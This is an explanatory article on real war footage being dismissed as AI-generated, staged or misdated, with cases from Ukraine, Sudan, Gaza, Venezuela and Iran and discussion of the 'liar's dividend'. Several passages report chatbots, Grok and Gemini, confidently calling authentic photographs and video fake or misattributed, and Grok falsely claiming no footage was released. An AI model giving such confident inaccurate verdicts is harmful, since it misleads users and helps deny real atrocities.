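# Authentic War Footage Dismissed as AI-Generated

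## What does it mean to dismiss real war footage as fake?

People dismiss real war footage when they reject an authentic photograph or video of a war as a fabrication. Governments, partisans and confused viewers all do this. The habit is much older than artificial intelligence, but since about 2022, when programs that produce realistic pictures reached the general public, anyone who wants to reject an image has been able to simply say that an AI model made it. Generative media, meaning images, video or audio that an AI model made or altered, can therefore lead people to disbelieve real recordings as well as to believe fakes.

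A case from Ukraine shows how this happens. In late November 2025, Russia's military command announced that it had captured the city of Kupiansk. On 12 December, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, published a video of himself in a bulletproof vest beside the battered sign at the city's entrance. A week later, on Vladimir Putin's annual call-in show, a presenter asked how Zelensky could dare to commit such a "fraud" (Pohorilov, 2025, *Putin responds to Zelenskyy's video near Kupiansk sign*). Putin called Zelensky a talented actor, mentioned that people say the sign looks different now, and asked why a president who controlled the city would stand on its doorstep. Reuters had already matched the buildings, petrol station and road layout in the video to satellite and file imagery of Kupiansk, but could not independently verify the date, according to its video script, *V061-UCRANIA ZELENSKI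 SOBRE AVANCES MILITARES* (2025).

### Four accusations in one word

A dismissal is a claim that an authentic recording is fake, whether the speaker is lying or mistaken. "Authentic" means that a camera recorded the event in question, where and when the person presenting the footage says it happened. "Fake" is a looser word that covers at least four accusations, and evidence that answers one may be useless against another.

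The newest accusation is that an AI model generated the file. In 2026, some Iranian opposition accounts said this about a photograph of children's graves at Minab (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). Because the accusation is about how the image was made, the camera's original file or a second person's recording of the same scene can help answer it.

To call footage staged, rather than AI-generated, is to claim that a real camera filmed people who were performing. A detector, which is software that estimates how likely a file is to be AI-generated, cannot test this claim because footage of actors also comes from a real camera. Many of the accusations against the Kupiansk video were of this kind or close to it. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, collected claims that Zelensky had recorded his message in a studio in front of a green screen,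 including one that the American film company Lucasfilm had shot it in Kyiv. As proof, Telegram channels circulated a clip of technicians filming Zelensky for a hologram. The clip was real, but it dated from June 2022 and showed him recording an address to European technology festivals.

Real footage is also dismissed as old or filmed somewhere else. This is often true, because war propaganda commonly uses decontextualised footage (a real recording with a false place, date or description), but it was false at Kupiansk. According to Nasha Niva's *Two Ukrainians went to the stella in Kupyansk*, Russian bloggers dated the video to 2022 and overlooked the phone in Zelensky's hand, a model that had been on sale for only a few months. Their better argument was that Russian drone footage, reportedly from the morning after the visit, showed torn netting and a far more damaged sign. Two Ukrainian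 women who filmed there the next day recorded the same damage, along with a drone tangled in the net, much like the one visible in Zelensky's video. Nasha Niva concluded that a strike had hit the sign after Zelensky left. The sign did look different, as Putin had heard, but this was not evidence against the video.

Chatbots can wrongly attribute real war photographs to a different conflict. EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes a photograph of a girl begging for food, which an Associated Press photographer took in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. A user asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to verify it, and Grok answered that the picture showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq in August 2014. Many users repeated the answer.

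Someone who makes the last accusation accepts that the recording is real but objects to its framing. In May 2025, a video from an aid site in Rafah showed lines of Palestinians waiting for food and cheering. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an organisation with American and Israeli backing, ran the site. Social media users called the video AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, found no signs of that. Alimardani and Rigot still regard the clip as propaganda, because it suggested that hungry people welcomed an operation that human rights groups had condemned. Viewers who make that objection are criticising the framing, whereas those who called the video AI-generated were dismissing a real recording, however good their reasons for distrusting the people who showed it.

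### The two errors

A viewer judging a clip can err by accepting a fake or by rejecting a real recording. The second error is a false positive, in which the viewer or the viewer's software wrongly identifies real footage as fake. Most public advice about deepfakes focuses on avoiding the first error, and such advice can make the second more common.

Suppose a hypothetical viewer watches 100 real clips and 100 fakes, and rejects any clip that looks odd beyond a certain point. Real war footage often looks odd because of smoke, darkness, shaking hands and heavy compression, so some real clips look as odd as the fakes. At first the viewer rejects 60 of the fakes and 5 of the real clips. After a warning about deepfakes, the viewer starts rejecting clips that look only slightly odd, and now rejects 90 fakes and 30 real clips. The viewer has not become better at telling real clips from fakes. But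 total mistakes have fallen from 45 to 40, so the viewer would score higher on a test that counted only correct answers, even though six times as many real clips are now rejected.

Getting better at telling real footage from synthetic, through a better eye or better outside evidence, would help viewers both believe fewer fakes and dismiss less real footage. Without that improvement, viewers who become more willing to answer "fake" will reduce the first error but increase the second. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many fakes are in circulation and how much harm each mistake does.

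### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) saw how a dishonest person could exploit this trade, and they named the result the "liar's dividend". It is the benefit that a person or state gains by falsely calling real evidence fake when everybody knows that fakes exist. They used the term in *Deep Fakes*, a draft they posted online in July 2018, and the final article appeared in the *California Law Review* in 2019.

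Most of the harms in *Deep Fakes* come from convincing people that something happened when it did not. Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend a harm "different in kind" because the liar denies something that did happen. They describe two ways for a guilty person to use the technology. One is to produce a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, which they consider risky because somebody may expose it. The other is to say that the genuine video is a deepfake. That claim becomes more believable as the public learns what deepfakes can do, so the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public".

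They also predicted that the cry of "fake news" would become "deep-fake news", and that authoritarian leaders would benefit as citizens stopped trusting what they saw and heard. They expected people to use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse to disbelieve whatever they already disliked. They also worried that news organisations might hold back real and disturbing reports for fear that the evidence would turn out to be false.

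The forecast was based on precedent and research on cognitive bias, and in 2018 there were few denials of this kind to count. It also doesn't separate how often liars use the tactic from how well it works. They might try it often and fail, or it might work only on people who would have rejected the evidence anyway. Even a long list of such denials can't show that anyone believes them.

### Liars and doubters

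The word "liar" fits a speaker who knows that the recording is real. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, use it this way in studying "strategic and false claims" by politicians caught in a scandal. In war it is often hard to tell what a speaker knows. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 19, 2025* (2025) treats Putin's remarks about Kupiansk as an attempt to conceal a defeat by discrediting the footage. The motive is plain enough, since the Russian command had announced the city's capture three weeks before Zelensky appeared there. But Putin attributed the point about the sign to unnamed others, and no outsider can show what he believed. "Dismissal" is the safer word because it doesn't imply that the speaker knows the footage is real.

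Many people who reject real evidence are not lying. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the attacks on Iran in June 2025, some Iranians assumed the government was exaggerating or inventing the death toll, because it had lied to them for decades. Some believed this until they saw the consequences themselves. Iranians also distrusted Israeli warnings about coming strikes. It would be odd to say that these people received a "liar's dividend", since their doubt put them in danger and any benefit from it went to the states dropping the bombs.

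Some people fall in between. They believe what they say but have not checked carefully because the conclusion suits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on technology threats at the human rights organisation WITNESS, described an example in Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). She said Iranian opposition and diaspora accounts used no forensic method when they rejected verified pictures of civilian casualties, and gave reasons such as "the lighting is too good".

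Sincere doubters and strategic liars call for different remedies. A sincere doubter lacks information, so matching the footage to satellite imagery may well change their mind. Better proof can only persuade a strategic liar's audience, because the liar already knows the footage is real.

### Denial before generative AI

Governments accused of atrocities have long been able to reply that nothing happened, that something else happened, or that what happened was justified. Photographs make the first reply hard to defend, so anyone who wants to use it has to discredit the photographs.

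The best-known modern example began on 30 September 2000, when a Palestinian cameraman working for the channel France 2 filmed 12-year-old Muhammad al-Durrah and his father under fire at a junction in the Gaza Strip. The boy's death became a symbol of the Palestinian uprising. Some supporters of Israel said Palestinians had staged the scene, and in 2005 the American historian Richard Landes popularised a word for the supposed practice, "Pallywood", from Palestine and Hollywood. Stein (2021), in *The Boy Who Wasn't Really Killed*, traces what she calls a "repudiation script" from the al-Durrah case through two later ones. In 2008 a camera caught an Israeli soldier shooting a bound Palestinian in the village of Ni'lin. Even after a court had convicted the soldier and his commander, a physicist still claimed the tape was doctored. In 2014 a security camera recorded the killing of two teenagers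 at Beitunia. An Israeli army spokesman suggested that the video was a forgery, but a Border Police officer later stood trial. Stein argues that by the 2010s the script had become a standard response to viral images of Palestinian death or injury. In an interview for Jadaliyya's *Rebecca L Stein, Screen Shots*, she called the accusation a convenient way to remove state violence from view once Palestinian activists carried smartphones.

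The accusers could point to some real cases of manipulation. In 2006 Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer for Reuters, used Photoshop to darken the smoke in a photograph of bombed Beirut, and critics of the press used the scandal to cast doubt on other pictures from Lebanon. Some accusers also changed their minds when shown evidence. In 2014 the writer David Frum alleged that photographs of two brothers in bloodied shirts in Gaza were fakes, then withdrew the charge and apologised to one of the photographers.

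Supporters of the Syrian government used the phrase "crisis actors" against the people in rescue videos and against the White Helmets, the volunteer rescuers who filmed many of the videos. The phrase originally meant people who play victims in emergency drills, and conspiracy theorists in the United States had already used it against survivors of mass shootings. The Syrian government made similar claims. After a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, President Bashar al-Assad told Agence France-Presse that the story was fabricated and questioned whether the children in the videos were dead. Later that year, investigators from the United Nations and the chemical weapons watchdog OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for the attack.

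None of these denials needed AI, but some took a lot of effort. In +972 Magazine's *How Israelis turned atrocity denial into an art*, the sociologist Ron Dudai recalls that people spent hundreds of hours on the al-Durrah footage, parsing camera angles and ballistics. By the Gaza war that began in 2023, he writes, it was enough to say "fake." The older term "Pallywood" also spread. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, cites a count by the Israeli group Fake Reporter in which mentions of the term on X rose by 5,838 per cent between October 2023 and July 2024. That figure includes people who were condemning the word, so it measures attention more than belief.

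AI-generated images can be used to revive old claims that real footage is fake. *Exploiting an Ai-Generated Image To Recycle the "Pallywood" Narrative* (Al-Khatib, 2025) describes an account that found an AI-generated picture on a pro-Palestinian page in October 2025 and used it to declare that the al-Durrah footage, filmed 25 years earlier, was also fake.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

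The most obvious change is that more people can make a convincing fake. *Deep Fakes* describes a *New York Times* reporter who, around the start of 2018, wanted to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. He needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt. The result was only semi-realistic, and he had to enlist someone with experience to get a better one. Schiff and colleagues date the change to the generative models that became popular in 2022, which let people without special skills produce realistic images, audio and even video quickly and cheaply. Convincing manipulation had previously taken professionals a good deal of time and money.

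War propaganda followed later. The Reuters Institute notes that misinformation early in the Israel-Hamas war still relied more on recycled or miscaptioned real footage, whereas AI-generated material surged in volume and visibility in the Iran war of 2026. This changed which accusations sound reasonable. A careful viewer who distrusted a clip in 2023 would first have asked whether it was old, but by 2026 it was just as natural to ask whether it was AI-generated.

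It's harder to say how much public awareness has grown, because it was already high. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 American survey in which 90 per cent of respondents said that altered images and video cause confusion. People knew about doctored pictures long before they could make one by typing a sentence, but they have since learned first-hand how easy it is.

Denial has become easier too. Alimardani and Rigot point out that the most effective way to cast doubt on war crimes used to be to stop their documentation by seizing footage or cutting the network, as the Ethiopian government did with its communications blackouts during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. Only a state could do that, but now anyone with a social media account can spread the same doubt by posting synthetic media or calling real media fake.

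Armies also give honest viewers new reasons to be suspicious. ISW's *Russia is Integrating AI Models into its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* counts at least 35 videos between June and August 2026 that its analysts suspect were altered with AI. In such videos, Russian sources add soldiers with flags to footage of identifiable places the soldiers have not reached, then combine the altered clips with authentic ones in a single montage. Viewers who reject the whole montage avoid believing in captures that never happened, but they also dismiss real footage.

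## Which real images from Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza were called fake?

### Ukraine

On 5 March 2022, nine days into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin met staff from Russian airlines. In a low-resolution clip, his hand seemed to pass through a microphone. According to the NZ Herald, a Reddit user posted the clip under the title "Green Screen Detected!", and the theory soon reached Twitter and Facebook. Snopes' *Did Zelenskyy ‘Troll’ Putin Over a Supposedly Fake Video?* traces it mainly to critics of Putin and of the invasion, who liked the suggestion that he was hiding somewhere safe while pretending to meet the public. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, also found tweets that called the clip a deepfake and used it to support theories about Putin's health.

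The video was easy to authenticate because higher-resolution copies were easy to find. In the versions that the *Daily Telegraph* and the Russian state outlets RT and Zvezda posted, Putin's hand goes behind the microphone. The photographer Mikhail Klimentyev also took pictures at the meeting. Tereszcuk (2022), in *Fact Check*, blamed the compression that social networks use to save space, which had removed the detail that separated the hand from the microphone's stem. Both fact-checkers were working on the clip by 8 March.

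Some posts paired the Putin clip with one of Zelensky pushing a microphone aside, supposedly to mock Putin by showing that Zelensky himself was really there. Snopes rated the story "unproven". It found the start of Zelensky's clip in an official address from the same evening, but the official versions don't include the moment with the microphone.

Viewers of the Putin clip had noticed a real visual oddity but were wrong about its cause. A month later, the Russian government relied on the same kind of mistake to deny a massacre.

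Russian troops left Bucha, a town outside Kyiv, at the end of March 2022. On the evening of 1 April, people began posting videos of bodies in civilian clothes lying along Yablunska Street. On 3 April, Russia's foreign ministry called the pictures "another hoax, a staged production and provocation" by Kyiv. *Russia’s Bucha ‘Facts’ Versus the Evidence* (2022), published by the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, sets out the ministry's argument. In a video filmed from a moving car, one corpse seemed to lift its arm and another, glimpsed in the wing mirror, seemed to sit up. The ministry also said that Russian forces had left on 30 March, that the mayor had declared the town free on the 31st, and that the so-called evidence had emerged only on the fourth day. VOA reported that the defence ministry also objected to the condition of the bodies, given that at least four days had passed.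 A Russian diplomat at the United Nations joked on Twitter that Ukraine would find better actors next time. The accusation was that people had posed as the dead, not that the footage was AI-generated.

Within a day, analysts had answered the claims about movement. Aurora Intel, a group that monitors conflicts online, slowed the video down and showed that the "arm" was probably a drop of water on the windscreen. The copies that circulated as proof left out the moments before and after the drop crossed the body, which made the illusion stronger. For DW's *Fact check* (2022), Dirk Labudde, a German professor of digital forensics, went through the video frame by frame and agreed. He attributed the second illusion to the curve of the mirror. As the car moved, the reflections of the body and the fixed objects around it changed shape together, so the body had not moved by itself.

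Answering the argument about dates required other evidence. Bellingcat noted that on the morning of 1 April the Russian outlet TV Zvezda was still reporting that Russian marines were clearing settlements in the area. The same morning, the secretary of Bucha's council said the town was still occupied and warned residents about mines and corpses. The mayor may have announced the liberation too early.

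Satellite images provided the strongest rebuttal. *The New York Times* compared footage of the street with satellite images from Maxar and found that some of the bodies had been there since 11 March and others since at least 19 March, when Russian forces held the town. The Moscow Times (2022) carried a separate check by Agence France-Presse (AFP), whose reporters had counted at least 22 corpses in civilian clothes on 2 April. Several of the bodies in AFP's photographs lay in the same positions in the satellite image from 19 March. This evidence doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a blurred arm. It was public by 5 April, two days after the ministry's statement.

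The satellite pictures show when the bodies were there, but to establish who killed them, investigators need testimony and other records, such as the accounts of residents who said that Russian soldiers had executed unarmed men. The Kremlin's spokesman rejected every accusation, and Russian federal investigators announced that they would pursue people who blamed Russian soldiers for the deaths. DW notes that Russia had already claimed in March that actors staged the attack on a maternity hospital in Mariupol.

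### Sudan

In Sudan, people were calling real recordings AI-generated before many fakes had appeared there. War broke out in April 2023 between the army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Supporters of the army soon spread a rumour that Hemedti was dead. When new recordings of him contradicted it, some said that the man in the videos was a double, a twin or even a humanoid robot, and others said that an AI model had made them. In African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*, Mohamed Suliman, a Sudanese technology activist, describes this campaign as psychological warfare. The earliest deepfake in his account of the war, a false video of the American ambassador, came to light only in August 2023.

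On 22 May 2023 the RSF released an audio message in Hemedti's name. *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023), an unsigned case file, gives the opinions of two forensic companies. Medex Forensics noticed stretches of pure digital silence, which suggested that the recording had at least been edited. DeepMedia ran overlapping two-second pieces of the audio through a detector it had trained on more than a million synthetic and two million genuine voice samples, in over 15 languages including Arabic. The detector rated the message authentic with 98 per cent confidence.

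These findings are compatible, because DeepMedia had only tested whether an AI voice generator produced the sound. It had not trained its detector on several of the generators that existed then. It also did not test for splicing, in which an editor assembles a new message from pieces of old recordings, and the silences might be a sign of splicing. Even an unedited recording of Hemedti's real voice would not have proved that he was alive on 22 May, since the RSF could have made it earlier. The rumour of his death was nevertheless false, and he still led the RSF in 2025.

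*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, about the rumour of Hemedti's death. Of 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after his supposed death, 52.6 per cent believed that it was real. The other 47.4 per cent, about 179 people, either distrusted it or were unsure. The figure doesn't separate these two groups or show how many doubters suspected AI rather than a double. Mohamed doesn't explain how Beam Reports recruited its respondents, so the result may not hold for Sudanese people in general. The survey may help explain why the rumour lasted, since 33.1 per cent of 557 respondents said that the news of Hemedti's death had made them happy.

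The politician Mubarak Ardol soon used the rumour to dismiss a recording of him talking with other political figures, which somebody leaked in the summer of 2023. According to Suliman, Ardol mocked the army's leader in the recording and said he was willing to accept any offer from the RSF. Ardol responded on Twitter with what he called a joint public statement, which Mohamed dates to 16 July and Suliman to June. He said his opponents had made the recording with AI, using samples of the speakers' voices available online. He added that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased", which Mohamed takes as a reference to Hemedti.

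The published evidence that Ardol's recording is real is weaker than the evidence about Bucha. Mohamed relies on Suliman's article and on unspecified public investigations. The article treats the denial as false but describes no forensic test, and Suliman was also one of Mohamed's two interviewees, so the sources are not independent. The most specific argument came from a commenter on Ardol's post, who pointed out that the recording had three speakers, a GPS device in the background and moments when two voices overlapped, and thought AI could not yet do this. That was a fair argument in 2023, but voice generators have improved so much that it would be weak evidence today.

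### How Sudanese commenters reacted

Mohamed's main contribution is a study of how people received Ardol's denial, with the replies to a real deepfake as a comparison. In March 2024, the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Burhan seemed to order attacks on civilians and the occupation of their homes. Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated.

For each post, Mohamed collected about 100 of the most-liked text comments, excluding any with profanity. Over three passes, Mohamed labelled each comment as trusting, distrusting, irrelevant, or indifferent to whether the recording was real. Mohamed then gave each distrusting comment one to three more labels for the commenter's stated reasons.

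Under Ardol's post, 91.4 per cent of 105 comments (96) distrusted the denial, 1.9 per cent (two) accepted it and 2.9 per cent expressed uncertainty. Under Gould's post, 82.1 per cent of 106 comments expressed distrust and 9.4 per cent (ten) expressed trust. The deepfake therefore fooled more commenters than the false claim of a deepfake did, but a difference of eight comments is weak evidence for a broader conclusion.

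The commenters also gave different reasons under the two posts. Under Ardol's, 35.2 per cent of the reasons expressed disbelief that AI had been used, 23.4 per cent were demands that Ardol answer for what he had said, and 16.4 per cent expressed distrust of him personally. A few people told him that he was too unimportant to fake. Under Gould's post, only 10.3 per cent of the reasons concerned AI, while 37 per cent concerned Gould's reputation or motives. In another 16.4 per cent, the commenters seem to have believed the fake recording and objected only to Gould's description of it. One of them defended the order Burhan had supposedly given, arguing that the buildings stood near military sites and that the RSF would bomb them anyway.

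Mohamed concludes that people judged the recordings by their politics and the speaker's reputation more than by skill in spotting AI, and warns that a better-made fake with a more welcome message might fool many of those who rejected Gould's. The comments on Gould's post support this well, since some people who distrusted the post still thought its recording was real. The comments on Ardol's post are weaker evidence, because people who disliked Ardol would have rejected his denial, but so would people who had listened carefully to the recording. Hemedti's case separates these explanations better, because the answer many people wanted was wrong, and nearly half of those who had seen a real video did not accept it. The Hemedti evidence comes from a survey and the Ardol evidence from comments, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

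Mohamed acknowledges most of the study's other limits. People who comment on political posts are probably more partisan than people who only read them, and X's algorithm had already influenced who saw each post. All the comments came from one platform. Nobody had asked the commenters whether they believed the recording, so Mohamed had to infer it, using rules that were generous in places. A comment that merely referred to something in Ardol's recording counted as distrust of his denial. Choosing the most-liked comments also favours views that are already popular. Mohamed originally planned to include an authentic video as a baseline, but the paper gives no figures for it. He dropped the posts about Hemedti's death because the first one was hard to trace and opinion had shifted over time. The 91.4 per cent is therefore good evidence that Ardol's excuse failed with the people who answered him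 on X, but little evidence of what other Sudanese thought.

### Gaza and Israel

Michigan Public (2023) reported that people were dismissing both dead Israelis and dead Palestinians as "crisis actors" within weeks of Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which began the war.

The best-known accusation of AI fakery concerned a photograph released by Israel. On 12 October, according to PolitiFact, the office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted pictures of babies it said Hamas had "murdered and burned". One picture seemed to show the charred body of an infant. Jackson Hinkle, an influencer hostile to Israel, said on X that it was AI-generated. As proof he attached a screenshot from the free online detector "AI or Not", which had classified the picture as synthetic. DW's *Fact check* (2023) reports that his post drew more than 20 million views.

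Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who later examined the Rafah video, found no sign that AI had produced the photograph, according to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*. When DW's fact-checkers ran the picture through "AI or Not" themselves, the tool did not classify it as AI-generated and displayed a warning that the image quality was poor. Another detector, Hive Moderation, rated the picture genuine. DW published these results on 10 November, four weeks after the Israeli post. In May 2026, the chief executive of the company behind "AI or Not" told NewsGuard that low image quality can sometimes contribute to a false positive.

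People also made such errors. In October 2023, a Community Note on X, a correction that users write and rate together, wrongly described a graphic image from the war as AI-generated. Poynter (2023) reported that the note later disappeared but did not identify the image.

Farid's analysis could not establish who the child in the photograph was or how the child died. People also had some reason to distrust the government that released it. Two days earlier, Israel's official X account had written of "40 babies murdered" at the kibbutz of Kfar Aza, based on a television report. The foreign ministry, which runs the account, told AFP the next day that it could not confirm any number. Israeli social security data later showed that the youngest of the 46 civilians killed at Kfar Aza was 14, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel social security data reveals true picture of Oct 7 deaths* (2023). An army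 colonel said that he had found a decapitated baby in its mother's arms at the kibbutz of Beeri and carried it out. But the same data recorded only one baby killed there, and that baby's mother survived.

The attackers did kill children. AFP's *How many children were killed in Hamas's October 7 attack?* (2024) counted 37 minors who died as a result of the attack, two of them babies. At the kibbutz of Nir Oz, searchers found the burned body of a two-year-old with the bodies of the child's parents and five-year-old twin sisters. People were right to doubt the story of the 40 babies, but its falsehood was not evidence that an AI model had made the photograph.

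Distrust of the source also explains much of the reaction to the video from the Rafah aid site in May 2025. In the foreground, a person in a baseball cap and camouflage face covering makes a heart sign with their hands while a crowd of Palestinians waits behind rows of fencing. Kassy Akiva posted the video on X on 27 May, citing a source who said that the crowd had broken through a roadblock Hamas set up to keep people from the aid, and was shouting "thank you America". Other users replied that the video was AI-generated, or that it "could just as easily have been". The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), which ran the site, had already been accused of staging a photograph of people collecting food parcels, as The New Arab's *Photograph of Gaza aid distribution slammed as Israeli 'propaganda stunt'* (2025) reported that day.

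People also had reasons to suspect AI in particular. Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* says the video looks odd and artificial in a way that is hard to define. Google had recently released Veo 3, a video generator, and *Time* magazine had used it to make a clip of imaginary Gazans receiving American aid.

Journalists authenticated the video within days. An NBC News investigation carried by NBC Miami (2025) matched the light poles and fences in the video to satellite images and Israeli drone footage of the site. Farid found that details stayed the same when the camera panned away and back, which is difficult for video generators. The logo on the person's sunglasses was crisp, the shadows were consistent with one another, and the audio, including the wind, fitted the scene. As GHF finished its third day of operation, The Daily Wire, a conservative American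 outlet, noted that investigators from the BBC and the Israeli group FakeReporter had also judged the video real.

GHF's spokesperson confirmed that its team had distributed the video, and sent Gizmodo a screenshot of iPhone metadata that included the location. Gizmodo asked for the raw file, which would have been much stronger evidence, but never received it. GHF also offered an interview with the cameraman but did not arrange one.

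None of these checks tested the story that came with the video. Light poles can show where a crowd stood, but not whether Hamas had blocked the road or why hungry people were cheering. GHF posted many similar scenes on its X page, showing laughter, heart signs and women thanking Donald Trump. ARIJ's *Manipulated Images and Denial of Starvation in Gaza* (2025) treats these posts as part of a campaign to present GHF's operation as safe and well organised.

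Supporters of Israel have used actual fakes to dismiss Palestinian suffering in general. In 2024, users shared a photograph of a hospital patient, altered to add a third leg, as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were synthetic. In December 2025, AI-generated videos of children in the rain spread while a storm was hitting Gaza's displaced families. The Israeli outlet Kikar HaShabbat called the videos a coordinated "pro-Palestinian propaganda campaign" and said its makers had turned to fabrication because authentic footage no longer moved people enough. The fact-checking site Misbar (2025) traced the videos and found that none of the accounts that first published them was Palestinian.

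Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. In May 2025 he posted a photograph of himself on the social network Bluesky. An anonymous American with more than 20,000 followers, who uses the name Rev. Howard Arson and was not a supporter of the war, noticed the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on Ismail's blanket. Image generators often garble text, so Arson took the words for botched versions of "realistic" and "specification" and suspected that Ismail himself was an AI creation. Ismail said his mother had bought the blanket at a local market before the war. Alimardani and Rigot add that misspelled English is common on cheap textiles in places where people treat it as decoration.

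Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, but the accusations continued. Gizmodo confirmed that he was real by checking his Palestinian identity card and holding a video call in which he walked around the room and showed the view from his window. GoFundMe also said it had verified his fundraising campaign. Gizmodo's article appeared no earlier than late June, at least several weeks after the accusation, and by then many of his potential donors had read that he was a fraud. Arson had deleted the claim because he could not prove it, but told Gizmodo he was still "very skeptical".

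Arson had also mistaken another real picture for an AI-generated one, and corrected the error himself. It showed Sahar AlAjrami, a woman in Gaza, sitting in rubble with two of her children. Her sandals had a panda logo and a string of nonsense letters. Arson later found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's Facebook listing from June 2022, months before image generators became widely available. The boy beside her had a cast on his leg because, she said, an Israeli drone had shot him in the foot. Arson thought people make such errors when half of what they see online is synthetic and they begin to assume the proportion is the same everywhere.

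## Which real images from the Iran wars and the Venezuela boat strikes were called fake?

### The boat off Venezuela

On September 2nd 2025, Donald Trump announced that the US military had killed 11 people on a speedboat from Venezuela that was allegedly carrying drugs. He posted a real video, apparently filmed by drones, of the boat exploding. Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, said that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had given Trump an AI-generated video as "proof", and cited a chatbot to support his claim.

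Ñáñez then posted what seems to be an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, which Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump's Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* translates. The answer rated the video "highly likely" to be AI-generated because the explosion resembled a simplified animation, the water looked stylised, and the video had a watermark and the word "UNCLASSIFIED". The US military often puts that word on footage it releases, so it isn't a sign of forgery. The answer expressed some uncertainty, but Ñáñez told his followers that the matter was proven. Other people asked Grok, which also cited the explosion and the water. It wrongly added that the Department of Defense had released no footage, although the department had posted the video on X on the day of the strike.

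Stewart, Ali and Holland (2025) reported for Reuters that an initial check with a detection tool had found no sign of manipulation, and that the agency was still verifying the video. The check was some evidence against Ñáñez's claim, but it could not show where the boat was or who was on it. Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity expert in Trinidad, told Guardian Media that the video was hard to verify without the original file. He said somebody could have run a real video through an AI tool, and a detector would then flag it.

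Relatives and friends gave better evidence that the strike had happened. Guardian Media reported that they had confirmed the identities of men who died. The following week Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said on state television that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people", according to Baird Maritime's *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang*. He denied that any of the dead belonged to the gang Trump had named. His argument conflicted with Ñáñez's claim, because the video Ñáñez had called fake was the best public evidence of the killings Cabello was denouncing.

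That week, Trump contradicted his staff, who had confirmed that a video of someone throwing objects out of a White House window was real. He said that when "something happens really bad" he should perhaps just blame AI.

### The war of June 2025

Three months before the boat strike, Israel and Iran had fought a short war, which the United States joined by bombing three Iranian nuclear sites. Most of the disbelief documented from that war concerned events rather than particular recordings. Some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing civilian deaths. Alimardani and Rigot write that Israel's warnings of coming strikes were also hard to judge, because some described the area in danger vaguely or inaccurately and some came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages were circulating too, so an alert that an Iranian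 ignored might have been either fake or real.

Alimardani and Rigot do not identify any photograph or video that these doubters rejected, and they offer no survey to show how common the disbelief was.

Fakes from these conflicts are better documented than real images that were called fake. *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* (Tuquero, 2025) describes AI-generated explosions, footage of a 2024 Ukrainian attack on Russia and recordings of flight simulators. Emmanuelle Saliba of the forensics company GetReal told BBC Verify that this was the first conflict in which she had seen people use generative AI at scale. A month later, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) warned in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that AI deception was outpacing analysts' ability to detect it. By the time a larger war began in 2026, Iranians and foreign viewers had already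 seen many convincing fakes of the earlier fighting.

### The graves at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, next to a Revolutionary Guards compound in the southern city of Minab.

Every early casualty figure came from Iranian officials or media, and the figures kept changing. Eikdar's *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?* (IranWire, 2026) traces the official toll from five students in the first hours to 108 people that night and 165 by the end of the second day. The head of the judiciary's news agency said that 110 students had died, but the 66 boys and 54 girls he listed add up to 120. The Iranian Red Crescent put the total at 175, and Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 of the dead were students. Reuters could not independently confirm the toll. In September, IBTimes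 UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) put the number of children at 123. Tolls often rise while rescuers are still digging, but people who already distrusted the government could point to the inconsistencies.

On 2 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. He wrote that they were for more than 160 girls. Iranian opposition accounts abroad soon called the picture AI-generated.

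In India, Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer who supports the ruling BJP, dismissed the photograph for a different reason. After a spokeswoman for the opposition Congress party shared it, he replied that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His post drew more than 600,000 views, and the next day he made the same claim about a second picture of the burial site. His claim that the photograph was taken in Indonesia contradicts the claim that it was AI-generated.

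Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, first ran a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online. It found Araghchi's post and a copy on the Reuters website, dated 2 March and credited to an Iranian source. The Iranian embassy in India had also posted four pictures of the burials. All of these images traced back to Iranian officials, so they did not rule out a forgery. Alt News then compared one of the embassy's pictures with Google Maps and found that it showed Minab's cemetery.

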